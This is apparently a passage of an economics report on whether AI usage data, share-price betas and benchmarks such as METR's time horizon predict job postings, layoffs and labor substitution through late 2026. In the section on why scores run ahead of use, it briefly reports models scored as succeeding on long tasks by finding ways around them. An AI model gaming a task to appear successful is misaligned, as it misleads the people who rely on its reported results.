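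Posting growth = 100 × [ln(1 + later postings) − ln(1 + earlier postings)]

Earlier postings are the monthly average over three months, and later postings are the monthly average over the next three, six or nine months. Adding one lets the formula work for a company with no postings. A company that goes from 300 postings a month to 290 scores about −3.4, close to the ordinary percentage change.

Finally, they compared companies within the same month to estimate how posting growth varied with the beta, adjusting for industry and nine company characteristics, including size, profitability, sales growth and past share returns.

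### What the betas predicted

The first four rows of the table use every month for which the economists had both a beta and later postings. The last three rows use only betas from September 26, 2025, three days before Anthropic released version 2.0 of Claude Code. Fixing the betas beforehand keeps investors' reaction to the release out of the measure. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

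| Difference in posting growth per standard deviation | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months: agentic beta alone | −0.87% | −2.11%* | −3.20%* |
| All months: broad AI beta alone | −0.05% | −0.41% | −2.14%* |
| All months: agentic beta, holding the broad beta constant | −1.28% | −2.47%* | −2.96%* |
| All months: broad AI beta, holding the agentic beta constant | +0.71% | +0.78% | −0.46% |
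| After Claude Code 2.0: agentic beta alone | −3.38% | −4.73%* | −4.33%* |
| After Claude Code 2.0: agentic beta, holding the broad beta constant | −2.37% | −4.15%* | −3.88%* |
| After Claude Code 2.0: broad AI beta, holding the agentic beta constant | −1.81% | −1.04% | −0.81% |

The average company in the sample posted 334 jobs a month, or 2,006 over six months. By the 4.15% estimate, a company one standard deviation more exposed to agents would post about 82 fewer jobs over the same period.

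The comparison around the release assumes that companies with high and low betas would otherwise have changed their job postings at the same pace. The economists found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in any month from January 2024 to the release. From October 2025 to June 2026, companies with higher betas posted relatively fewer jobs in every month. The gap was widest in January 2026, at 7.6% per standard deviation of beta.

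The economists divided companies into four equal groups by their betas before the release. Over the next nine months, average postings rose 7.1% in the group with the lowest betas and fell 0.5%, 1.6% and 1.3% in the other three. None of those three falls was statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the gap is between the lowest group and the other three, and the most exposed companies did about as well as those in the middle. If agents were replacing workers in proportion to a company's exposure, growth in postings should have been lower in each more exposed group.

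### Why total tokens predicted nothing

The broad beta in the table comes from an index that combines weekly growth in OpenRouter's total tokens, dollar spending and active users. By itself, it predicted slower growth in job postings only at nine months, and it had no significant effect at any horizon once the agentic beta was added to the equation. Tokens from responses that did not end in a tool call also had no reliable relation to hiring.

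Headline token totals therefore deserve less weight as a labor indicator than they usually get. In the six months before the Claude Code release, agentic tokens made up about 9% of OpenRouter's volume. Growth in non-agentic tokens, the other 91%, did not improve a forecast of job postings. OpenRouter's total is now mostly agentic, so its total and agentic volumes should move more closely together. Google's monthly total still mixes business agents with consumer products.

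The broad index includes spending, so the result is also a reason to be cautious about forecasts based on AI revenue. But the index combines three series, and the economists did not report results for spending alone.

The link between agentic tokens and hiring also depends on the type of model. The economists calculated separate betas for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and for closed models such as Claude. After the release, a company with a closed-model beta one standard deviation higher had 4.67% lower posting growth over six months. The open-weight beta had no effect (+0.22%). Open-weight models supplied 9% of agentic tokens in the weeks used to calculate the pre-release betas, but about 70% of the tokens in agent and coding tasks that OpenRouter sampled between June and October 2026. A forecaster who tracks all agentic tokens on OpenRouter today is therefore mostly tracking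 open-weight tokens, which had no relation to hiring.

### Which jobs companies stopped advertising

The decline affected nearly all jobs below senior level. With the broad beta held constant, a company one standard deviation more exposed to agents had 4.54% lower growth in non-senior postings over the six months after the release. For senior postings the figure was 0.39%, and the true difference could easily be zero. Postings that asked for at least six years of experience showed no decline either.

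Both junior and other jobs were affected. Growth was 4.97% lower for postings with junior titles, which make up about a tenth of the total, and 3.69% lower for all other postings, a difference that could be due to chance. Jobs asking for a year of experience or less also did no worse than jobs asking for two or more. In their payroll study, however, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found losses only among the youngest workers. They grouped workers by age, and a 24-year-old can hold a job that asks for two years of experience.

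Job advertisements that expect applicants to use AI tools declined by only 0.17%, while growth in all the others was 5.23% lower. This is consistent with companies wanting fewer workers and wanting them to work with AI. However, only 2.3% of postings mention AI tools, and the difference between the two groups is significant only at the looser 10% level.

Pay in the advertisements did not fall. Companies with higher betas offered slightly higher pay at every horizon, but after adjustments the difference was mostly too small to distinguish from zero. A change in the mix of jobs could hide a pay cut, because the economists compared average pay across all of a company's postings that stated a salary. If a company advertising ten junior jobs at $50,000 and ten senior jobs at $150,000 drops two of the junior jobs, its average rises from $100,000 to about $105,600, although no job pays more than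 before.

Other details fit less well with the idea that agents are doing the work. The economists report a widespread decline, which extends to physical work that a coding agent cannot do. Growth in postings was 2.80% lower for production, transportation and material-moving jobs, compared with 2.67% for sales and office jobs and 2.27% for management, business and science jobs. By industry, the largest decline was in health, at 6.71%. High technology and telecommunications showed almost none, although technology companies should have been the first to respond to a better programming agent.

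One explanation is that companies cut jobs of all kinds to pay for AI or because they expected to need fewer people. Another is that the beta captures some other trait, such as sensitivity to business conditions, that slowed hiring across the company. The smaller decline in senior jobs doesn't settle the question, because companies worried about sales often stop hiring juniors first.

### How exposure scores did in the same test

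If agents replace particular tasks, exposure scores should also predict which companies post fewer jobs. Borri and colleagues gave each company an average score based on the mix of jobs it was advertising just before the release. They did this with three sets of scores: those by Eloundou and colleagues, a 2020 set by the economist Michael Webb, who compared job descriptions with the text of AI patents, and Anthropic's observed exposure. The table shows what each set predicted on its own after the release, with the usual adjustments.

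| Posting growth per standard deviation | 6 months | 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score | +2.79% | +1.93% |
| Webb's exposure score | −0.92% | −1.02% |
| Anthropic's observed exposure | −0.18% | −1.18% |
| Agentic beta | −4.73%* | −4.33%* |

None of the three scores was statistically significant, and the best-known one had the wrong sign. When the economists put each score in the same equation as the agentic beta, the beta's effect hardly changed. Before adjustments, companies with higher Webb scores posted significantly more jobs.

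Observed exposure did better in the comparison that uses all months. A company one standard deviation higher on this measure had 2.61% lower posting growth over nine months. The result is statistically significant and close to the 3.20% for the agentic beta. But Anthropic built the measure partly from Claude use in November 2025 and published it in March 2026, so nobody could have used it to make these predictions at the time.

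The results by job type are similar. Companies with high betas cut postings in the most exposed half of occupations about as much as in the other half, whichever exposure score the economists used. Either the scores are poor guides to what agents can do, or the decline in postings has little to do with agents taking over tasks. The economists favor the first explanation, but the second remains plausible because of the figures for truck and warehouse jobs.

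### What share prices can and can't reveal

A company can have a high agentic beta without using any AI agents. Investors may have bought its shares because they expected it to save on labor eventually, or because it sells something that agents need. To check the measure, the economists searched companies' financial reports for references to AI agents. On average, 5.5% of companies mentioned them within six months, and companies with a beta one standard deviation higher were 1.39 percentage points more likely to do so. Executives of companies with higher betas also mentioned agents slightly more often on earnings calls. These differences are statistically solid but small, and companies that mention agents may not be using them.

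The pre-release betas were also estimated from little agentic use. OpenRouter handled about 7 trillion agentic tokens from April to September 2025, less than 2% of what it handled in September 2026 alone. A few unusual weeks, such as those during the sharp fall in June, may have strongly influenced which companies counted as exposed.

A companion paper, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), measured companies' sensitivity to overall AI use on OpenRouter between January 2024 and April 2026. Shares of the most sensitive fifth of companies outperformed those of the least sensitive fifth by 0.604% a week, which would compound to about 37% over a year. A gap that large is unlikely to be an ordinary reward for risk, and the paper suggests that investors may have been revising their expectations about which companies would gain from AI. Results for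 agentic use alone were positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The paper also reports that occupational exposure scores explain less than 2% of the differences in how investors price AI across occupations.

Job postings are also an imperfect measure of employment. A company can hire five people from one posting, fill a job through a referral, or post a job that it never fills. It also needs fewer postings when fewer people quit, even if its workforce stays the same size. Publicly listed companies are larger than most employers, so the results don't cover the small firms that make up most of Ramp's heavy spenders.

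### One autumn, examined many ways

The economists repeated their analysis with many variations, which makes it unlikely that the result depends on one arbitrary choice. When they estimated betas over 20 to 34 weeks, the six-month effect ranged from −1.53% to −2.32%. Two other definitions of posting growth gave similar results, although the nine-month effect was no longer statistically significant when they included both betas and used a single month instead of an average. When they compared jobs within the same occupation, they still found a 3.28% effect six months after the release. The relation also held both among companies whose postings were growing quickly and among those whose postings were shrinking.

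Shares of certain kinds of companies, such as small or highly profitable ones, tend to move together. When the economists removed five such common patterns from the returns, the six-month effect fell from 2.11% to 1.46%, so the original beta probably partly reflected ordinary differences between companies.

All the variations rely on a single episode. Judging by the number of observations, the nine-month estimates use betas from only four starting months, July to October 2025, and the periods over which they measure later postings overlap almost completely. The six-month estimates use seven starting months. The comparison across all months therefore covers much the same period as the one around the Claude Code release. If something else in late 2025, such as the federal government shutdown that began two days after the release, hurt hiring at companies with high betas, it would look like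 an effect of agents.

The study also predicts only in a loose sense. Each beta comes from before the postings it is compared with, which is better evidence than two series moving together. But the economists estimated the size of the relation from the same postings they say it predicts, and they chose the release knowing that agentic use took off just after it. A forecaster in September 2025 would not have known whether a high beta meant more hiring or less, or which model release would matter.

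Borri and colleagues could run a stronger test now by publishing the latest betas with a predicted effect and checking that prediction against job postings a year later. The betas might forecast poorly for individual companies, because on its own the agentic beta accounts for less than 1% of the variation in companies' posting growth six months after the release.

### From comparing companies to the whole economy

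Even if every estimate is correct, the study does not show that rising token volume comes before a national fall in hiring. Like Ramp's studies, it can't distinguish jobs that were lost from jobs that moved between companies. Its method also removes any change common to all companies in a given month, so if agents reduced postings by the same number at every company, the estimated effect would be zero.

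In the simple four-group comparison, job postings averaged across the groups were about 0.9% higher in the nine months after the release than in the three months before it. Agentic tokens rose 66-fold between September 2025 and June 2026. The postings comparison is rough because it ignores seasonal hiring and counts every company equally, but it shows no sign of a general collapse in job advertising.

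The national labor market has not tracked token volume either. In late September, Berger (2026) concluded in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, an economist's regular review of weekly and monthly data, that the year's recovery was regaining momentum. But employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000, and revisions took 78,000 jobs off the figures for September and October. Yet unemployment fell to 4.0%, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*.

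The November losses were mostly in sectors where agents are unlikely to be the cause. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transportation and warehousing lost 13,000, and government lost 12,000. Manufacturing gained 13,000 with help from investment in AI, and construction gained 8,000. Comparing total AI investment with total employment would combine the jobs gained from building data centers with any jobs lost at the data centers' customers.

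The unemployment rate is an especially poor gauge of reduced hiring because it counts only people who are looking for work. A graduate who gives up and goes back to school is no longer counted. The US labor force shrank by about 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year. Retirement and many other causes also shrink the labor force, so its decline is not evidence of AI's effect, but it could hide one. Rainey quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who read the same report as strong because employers were running out of people to hire.

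Output per hour worked would show some effects of automation that employment figures don't. It rises when a company makes the same amount with fewer people, and also when it keeps everyone and produces more. But short-term changes are hard to interpret. If agents saved 1% of all working hours in a year and output stayed the same, productivity growth would be about one percentage point higher. US productivity growth changed by several times that amount between 2022, when productivity fell, and 2024, when it rose by more than 2%, before agents made up a meaningful share of AI use.

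### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Announced layoffs seem to offer a more direct count. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps companies' laid-off employees find new work, tallies US job cuts and the reasons employers give. Employers attributed 54,694 cuts to AI in 2025 through November, under 5% of the total (BenefitsPRO, 2025). In the same months of 2026, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, or 21%, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on Challenger's data.

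That is a rise of 160%, but total announced cuts fell 41% over the same period, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Cuts that employers did not blame on AI roughly halved, and employers' hiring plans rose 36%. Any wave of layoffs AI caused was too small to stop total layoffs from falling steeply.

The monthly figures are also erratic. In November, employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, more than 16 times the October count. The usage data show no sign of a similar jump in agent use. Agentic tokens on OpenRouter had been growing by roughly 40% a month.

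A single announcement can cause a jump like this. In November, Procter & Gamble said it planned to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, the most of any industry. Announced cuts in Ohio, Procter & Gamble's home state, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later. So one company's four-year plan probably accounts for much of the month's total, although most of those jobs still exist. Automation at a factory or warehouse may also mean robots and conveyor belts, which use few or no tokens.

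The stated reason for layoffs is another weak point, because blaming AI may make a company sound efficient to investors, while blaming falling sales makes it sound as if it is in trouble. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports advice from Challenger and Lightcast that a plan for AI-related cuts must name the work that AI will change. Many announcements are vaguer. A company may also understate AI's role by saying "restructuring" if blaming AI would anger its staff.

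Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said November's count differed in which companies cited AI, pointing to consumer goods makers and insurers as well as technology companies (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record. If the spread into new industries continued for several months, it would be harder to explain as one company's plan.

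Challenger's count also misses most of the ways companies replace labor. US employers normally lay off or discharge well over a million people a month, so the 13,000 or so a month that they attribute to AI are around 1% of the total. More importantly, companies don't announce it when they stop hiring juniors. Reduced hiring is the main effect in the payroll data on young workers, and the agent study measures it through job postings.

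### Graduates and wages

Research on particular groups of workers finds changes that don't show up in national totals. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, examines new college graduates by major. Among those in the majors most exposed to AI, the share employed soon after graduation fell by five percentage points, and earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors. A marketing graduate who takes a job in a shop is still employed, so neither payroll totals nor the unemployment rate would record a loss.

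*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using Anthropic's usage data. It reports no detectable change in employment in the most exposed occupations after 2023, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth. The reported loss totals $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

This seems to contradict the agent study, in which employers with high betas advertised fewer jobs but did not offer lower pay. Both results could be true, because advertisements show the pay for new hires while Edlich and Slok studied pay across whole occupations, and their data end before most of the growth in agents. But there are also reasons to doubt their result. They found no significant effect on top earners and a 24.3% decline among service workers, although managers and programmers use Claude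 far more than waiters or cleaners do. Anthropic's usage data also begin about a year after the wage changes they attribute to AI.

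## Do benchmarks forecast labor substitution better than usage data?

Benchmark scores can come earlier than usage data, because testers can run a new model within days of its release, before most firms have tried it. Usage data contain no information about a job until somebody pays for a model to do part of it.

That head start is the main argument for benchmarks, since a firm can't automate work until a model can do it. Falling prices also don't distort benchmark scores as they do spending. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of math, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the cost of using AI for office work fell at the same rate, a refund that costs the retailer 13 cents to process today would cost about one cent next year. Its AI spending on refunds would fall by more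 than 90% while it automated just as many.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, bases forecasts on a benchmark from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer also says that people often share METR's graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large part of the knowledge workforce.

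### The case for revenue

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made the opposite case in *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025). Employers pay knowledge workers tens of trillions of dollars a year, and AI developers earn only a tiny fraction of that. Patel argues that if models could do this work, firms would adopt them faster than they hire people, since a model can read a company's files in minutes and a bad choice is easy to undo. He concludes that models still lack abilities that people have, and that slow diffusion is mostly an excuse.

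Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that diffusion really is slow because firms need years to change their procedures. They also argue that a high score on a bar exam is weak evidence that a model can practice law. Patel agrees that high scores need not bring quick job losses, but if he is right, revenue and job losses could both jump once models gain the missing abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that even very able models would spread gradually, so usage data would give years of warning.

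Patel's argument has a gap because competition can keep AI developers' revenue far below the value of the work their models do. Suppose knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year and models take over a tenth of their work at 3 cents per dollar of wages, the lower of Ramp's two cost ratios. AI developers would earn $90 billion, about half of what Menlo Ventures says businesses now spend on AI. Revenue alone therefore doesn't show that job losses on that scale are very unlikely, though payroll records do.

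Tests on real work support him more directly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that published the test. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Epoch is only one employer and its work is unusual, so a payroll bureau might get a different result.

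### Benchmarks built from paid work

Three benchmarks resemble paid work more closely than exam questions do. The scores for the first two date from late 2025, so current models may do much better.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success | Best score and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (OpenAI) | Documents, spreadsheets and other work products from 44 occupations | Professionals who don't know which is which rate the model's work at least as good as a person's | 47.6% in September 2025, 70.9% in December 2025 |
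| Remote Labor Index (Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety) | 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay | Evaluators think a client would accept the work | 2.5% in October 2025 |
| Time horizon (METR) | Software tasks that METR has timed people doing | The model finishes the task | Half of tasks that take a person about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026 |

GDPval would have pointed to heavy job losses, but in the payroll data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations was about 4% higher in June 2026 than in November 2022. GDPval's tasks took experienced professionals about seven hours on average, and by the end of 2025 graders preferred or accepted the best model's version in seven cases out of ten. Each task starts with clear instructions and the necessary files, whereas much of an employee's day at the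 retailer goes into finding out what a customer wants, which colleague knows the answer, and whether last month's exception still applies.

The best agent completed six of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects acceptably, so a forecaster using the Index would have expected AI to leave freelancers almost untouched. But in Stevens's study of Ramp customers, freelance marketplaces' share of spending had already fallen by more than three-quarters by the time of that result. AI may have caused only part of that fall. The Index includes a lot of design, video and 3D work, while writing and translation were among the freelance jobs hurt most.

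The Index's evaluators compare the agent's work with a professional's, but a client who can get passable product descriptions for 3% of the price may accept something worse, or stop buying professional-quality work altogether.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR's time horizon is the measure that forecasters most often extrapolate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. This length, the model's time horizon, was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

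Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023 (margin of error 104 to 158 days). METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to 12 after correcting a mistake in its statistical model. If the trend continued, the best models of December 2026 would have a horizon of about 60 hours, or a week and a half of full-time work.

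It is hard to forecast jobs from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raymond and Dillon's study of GitHub Copilot begins in 2023, when the best models could complete software tasks of only a few minutes, yet it found that hiring of junior engineers fell by about 40% at firms that adopted the tool. Task length later rose about sixfold between o3 and Opus 4.6, but over roughly the same period, from July 2025 to June 2026, the employment gap for young workers in exposed occupations widened only from 15% to 19%.

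METR's time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking a person between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model that moves from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that moves from 30 minutes to five hours, although both look like a tenfold gain on METR's graph. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues more broadly that benchmarks can usually rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another. Forecasters need that measurement to estimate how many jobs a higher score puts at risk.

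### Why scores run ahead of use

Some successes on benchmarks would not be successes at work. Metavert reports that on METR's tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate, for example because the model had found a way around the task. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's research, notes that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed a coding benchmark because of poor code quality and broken conventions.

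Results on tasks that a computer can check may also overstate how well models do on other tasks. METR's November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially on some abilities but were weaker where a task required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

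Most benchmark scores also measure how often a model succeeds on one try, while an employer needs it to succeed nearly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests this kind of reliability with 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. To pass a group under the strict measure, a model has to answer each variant correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in total.

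| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Small differences in success on one try become large when models must succeed on every try. Opus 5.5 trails Astra by 6.6 points on the first measure and 29.4 on the second.

The strict scores would be even lower if errors fell at random. With a 2.2% chance of error on each try, Astra would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time. It does better because its errors cluster on particular questions. On average across the 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions it got right on only some tries. Consistent errors are easier for an employer to handle. If the retailer's assistant always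 misreads photos of damaged goods, the retailer can send those cases to a person, but if it occasionally misreads any kind of photo, someone has to check them all.

This exam understates how well models would do on ordinary simple work, because its designers kept only questions that some model had answered wrong. They also dropped questions that fewer than three of four people could answer. Even so, a single person answered 90.8% of the remaining original questions correctly, less than the leading models scored on one try. Employers already tolerate unreliable workers, but they have had a long time to build procedures around people's mistakes, and models tend to make different ones. Almost three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images that people found easy to read.

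### The cost of checking

An employer that can't rely on every answer has to check them, and checking can cost more than the model. Suppose an employee checks each result and does the job by hand if the model got it wrong. Using the model saves money if

Success rate > (cost of an attempt + cost of checking) ÷ cost of doing the job by hand

Processing a refund by hand costs the retailer $2, and an attempt by the stronger model costs 12 cents. If checking a refund takes one minute, which costs 40 cents, the model saves money as long as it succeeds more than 26% of the time. If checking takes four minutes, it has to succeed more than 86% of the time.

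The 50% success rate in METR's best-known measure therefore has no special meaning for an employer, since it would be ample in the first case and useless in the second. The formula also suggests that labor substitution should start with work that is quick to check, such as code that either passes its tests or doesn't. AI developers have made their fastest gains on that kind of task. A legal strategy or a research plan can take nearly as long to check as to write, so a model could score well on such work for years before a firm needed fewer people.

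The retailer could also skip the checks. At 97% accuracy, 10,000 refunds a month would include 300 wrong ones, and the decision would depend on what a wrong refund costs, which benchmark scores don't measure.

### Task length in actual use

Anthropic has estimated from its own usage records how long a task Claude can complete. Claude judged whether the task in each transcript from the November 2025 sample had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed to do it. The success rate on the API fell from about 60% for tasks under an hour to about 45% for tasks over five hours. The table gives a rough comparison of the task length at which Claude succeeded half the time with METR's figures.

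| Source | Model | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 hours |
| METR's tests | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| Claude API records | Models before Opus 4.5 | 3.5 hours |
| Claude chat records | Models before Opus 4.5 | About 19 hours |

The API figure is between METR's two, but some of that apparent agreement is luck. The success rate falls by only about three points for each extra hour, so if Claude had overrated its own success by five points, the API figure would drop to about two hours. METR gave every model the same tasks, while API customers choose what to automate and presumably avoid what they expect to fail. Anthropic points out that a better model might not raise the usage figure, because customers may respond by giving it harder work.

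The 19-hour chat figure is even less comparable. Anthropic got it by extending a fitted line, and people in a chat can break a job into pieces and correct each one. The figure therefore describes what a person and Claude can finish together, and an employer who read it as Claude's ability to work alone would greatly overestimate that ability.

OpenAI has since published a similar comparison for its own researchers in *Research acceleration* (2026). In October 2026, its agents finished, without anyone stepping in, an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The figure was 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

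By that measure, agents at OpenAI reached 50% success on tasks of perhaps two or three hours, whereas METR had put a model released eight months earlier at 12 hours. The two should differ, because research is harder to specify than METR's software tasks and OpenAI's researchers have reason to delegate work that agents can barely do. But a forecaster who took METR's horizon as the length of job a company could hand over to agents would have overestimated that length at least fourfold, even at a company with excellent access to models and staff who know how to use them.

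OpenAI's usage figures grew faster than its success rates. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would be about $600,000 over 250 working days. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) describes how fast this spending has grown recently. Part of the spending reflects how cheap the agents are for OpenAI, which does not pay its own list prices.

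OpenAI also asked 101 of its employees what they would give up to keep the agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access. That comes closer to measuring labor substitution than any token count or test score does, but the question was hypothetical and the respondents work for a company that sells agents. People still did much of the work. In OpenAI's data for the first seven months of the year, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

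The same Rundown AI article describes an Anthropic measure that falls between a benchmark and a usage count. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad request under supervision. The estimate weights tasks by how long people would take to do them, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If payroll bureaus or insurers published a similar series, it would show changes in who does the work much more directly than their AI bills do.

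### Exposure scores disagree with one another

Exposure scores turn judgments about AI's abilities into a forecast for each occupation, so they could connect benchmarks to jobs. Researchers build these scores from very different data, however. Eloundou and colleagues used ratings of tasks, Webb used the text of patents, and Edward Felten and two colleagues linked progress on AI benchmarks to the human abilities that each occupation requires.

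The results differ accordingly. Kharazian and colleagues cite Martha Gimbel and her coauthors (2026), who compared seven such measures and found computer programmers in the 99th percentile on one and the 88th on another. Among about 800 occupations, those percentiles correspond to roughly 8th and 96th place. Programmers would be in the most exposed fifth either way, so the difference would not affect a study that only sorts occupations into fifths, but it would matter to a forecaster who ranks occupations to predict which will shrink first.

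Some of the disagreement comes from leaving out how well AI does the work. Anthropic has tried to correct for this with "effective AI coverage", the share of a worker's day that Claude could perform successfully. Data entry workers score higher on this measure than on a simple count of tasks. Only two of their nine tasks appear in Claude's records, but one of them, reading and entering data from documents, takes up most of the day, and Claude does it well. Microbiologists score lower because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the laboratory work that takes most of their time.

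Allowing for failures also lowers Anthropic's estimate of how much AI will add to US labor productivity growth over the next decade, from 1.8 percentage points a year to about 1.0. Both estimates are based on what models could do in late 2025, and newer models can do more.

A more basic problem is that most exposure scores never change, so they can suggest which occupations AI will affect but not when hiring will turn. They also give two firms with the same mix of jobs the same score, even if one has bought thousands of AI seats and the other none.

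### Longer warning or a closer link

Benchmarks give earlier warning than usage data. Model developers and testers publish scores around the time of a release, and firms then need months or years to buy the model and rearrange work around it. Usage data appear only once that process has begun. But a leading indicator also needs a consistent lead, and the time between a given score and a fall in hiring is unknown. Junior programmers had trouble finding work when models' time horizons were minutes long. Those horizons have since grown more than a hundredfold, but the effect on hiring has not grown nearly as much.

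Usage data are closer to actual work than benchmarks are. AI can't take over a task at a firm that doesn't use it, although employers may stop hiring because they expect to use it later. But usage hasn't had a stable relation to labor demand either, since agentic tokens on OpenRouter rose 66-fold over nine months while job postings hardly moved.

Usage data and benchmarks also give different kinds of false signal. Usage can fall for reasons unrelated to automation, as agentic tokens did in June 2025. Benchmark scores for the best models almost never fall, but they rise with nearly every release, so a forecaster who treated each rise as a sign of job losses would always be predicting them. Only a change in how fast scores rise could be informative, and Fithian's results suggest that some of these changes come from the measurement scale.

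Benchmarks also stop being informative when models outgrow them. METR's older tests became too short for the best models, several of which, including GPT-5.5, had no time horizon as of October 2026, according to Metavert. METR's November update adds longer tasks, which keeps the test useful but changes what the series measures, much as the Census Bureau's new question did for AI adoption. Outside testers can still assess models that have outgrown the scale. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, though unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. Such judgments are useful to experts but hard to put into a forecasting equation.

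No published study appears to have compared benchmarks with usage data as forecasters of jobs. Usage has a slight advantage because a market-based measure of it has been tested against later data. Borri and colleagues found that the sensitivity of share prices to agentic tokens predicted later job postings, while exposure scores, which estimate what AI could do, mostly did not. Their comparison did not include benchmark scores.

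A study could now compare benchmarks and usage data as predictors of labor substitution. GDPval covers 44 occupations, and its scores could be broken down by occupation and dated to each model's release. The Anthropic Economic Index gives the automated share of Claude use for many of the same occupations. A researcher could take both sets of numbers as of the end of 2025, use each to predict the hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 in those occupations during 2026, and compare the errors with those of a forecast based only on past hiring. With only 44 occupations, the test would miss small differences, but it would show whether either one predicted hiring better than the past trend did.

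## What did usage data for electricity and computing forecast?

Records of AI use cover only a few years, too short a period to show whether AI use changes direction before employment does. Electricity, computers and the internet have longer records. Forecasts based on usage figures from the time would have been wrong for all three, though in different ways.

### Motors in American factories

Factories began to run machinery on electric motors in the 1880s. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) tracks the spread of motors by their share of the power capacity driving machines in US manufacturing. The table shows that share alongside his figures on output and hours worked, rescaled so that 1899 is 100. Motor capacity is calculated from his totals.

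| US manufacturing | 1899 | 1909 | 1919 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors' share of power capacity | Under 5% | 25% | 53% | 78% |
| Electric motor capacity, million horsepower | Under 0.5 | 4.6 | 15.6 | 33.7 |
| Output | 100 | 158 | 222 | 364 |
| Hours worked | 100 | 139 | 174 | 165 |
| Output per hour | 100 | 114 | 128 | 220 |

In the ten years to 1919, the motors' share rose by 28 points, output per hour rose 12%, and labor hours grew by a quarter. As the share rose by another 25 points, output per hour rose 72% and hours fell 5%. A forecaster extrapolating from the earlier decade would have expected output per hour to rise by about 11% and factories to need more labor.

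Growth in motor capacity would have been an even worse guide to productivity. It was more than ninefold in the first decade, more than threefold in the second and only about twofold in the third, when productivity surged.

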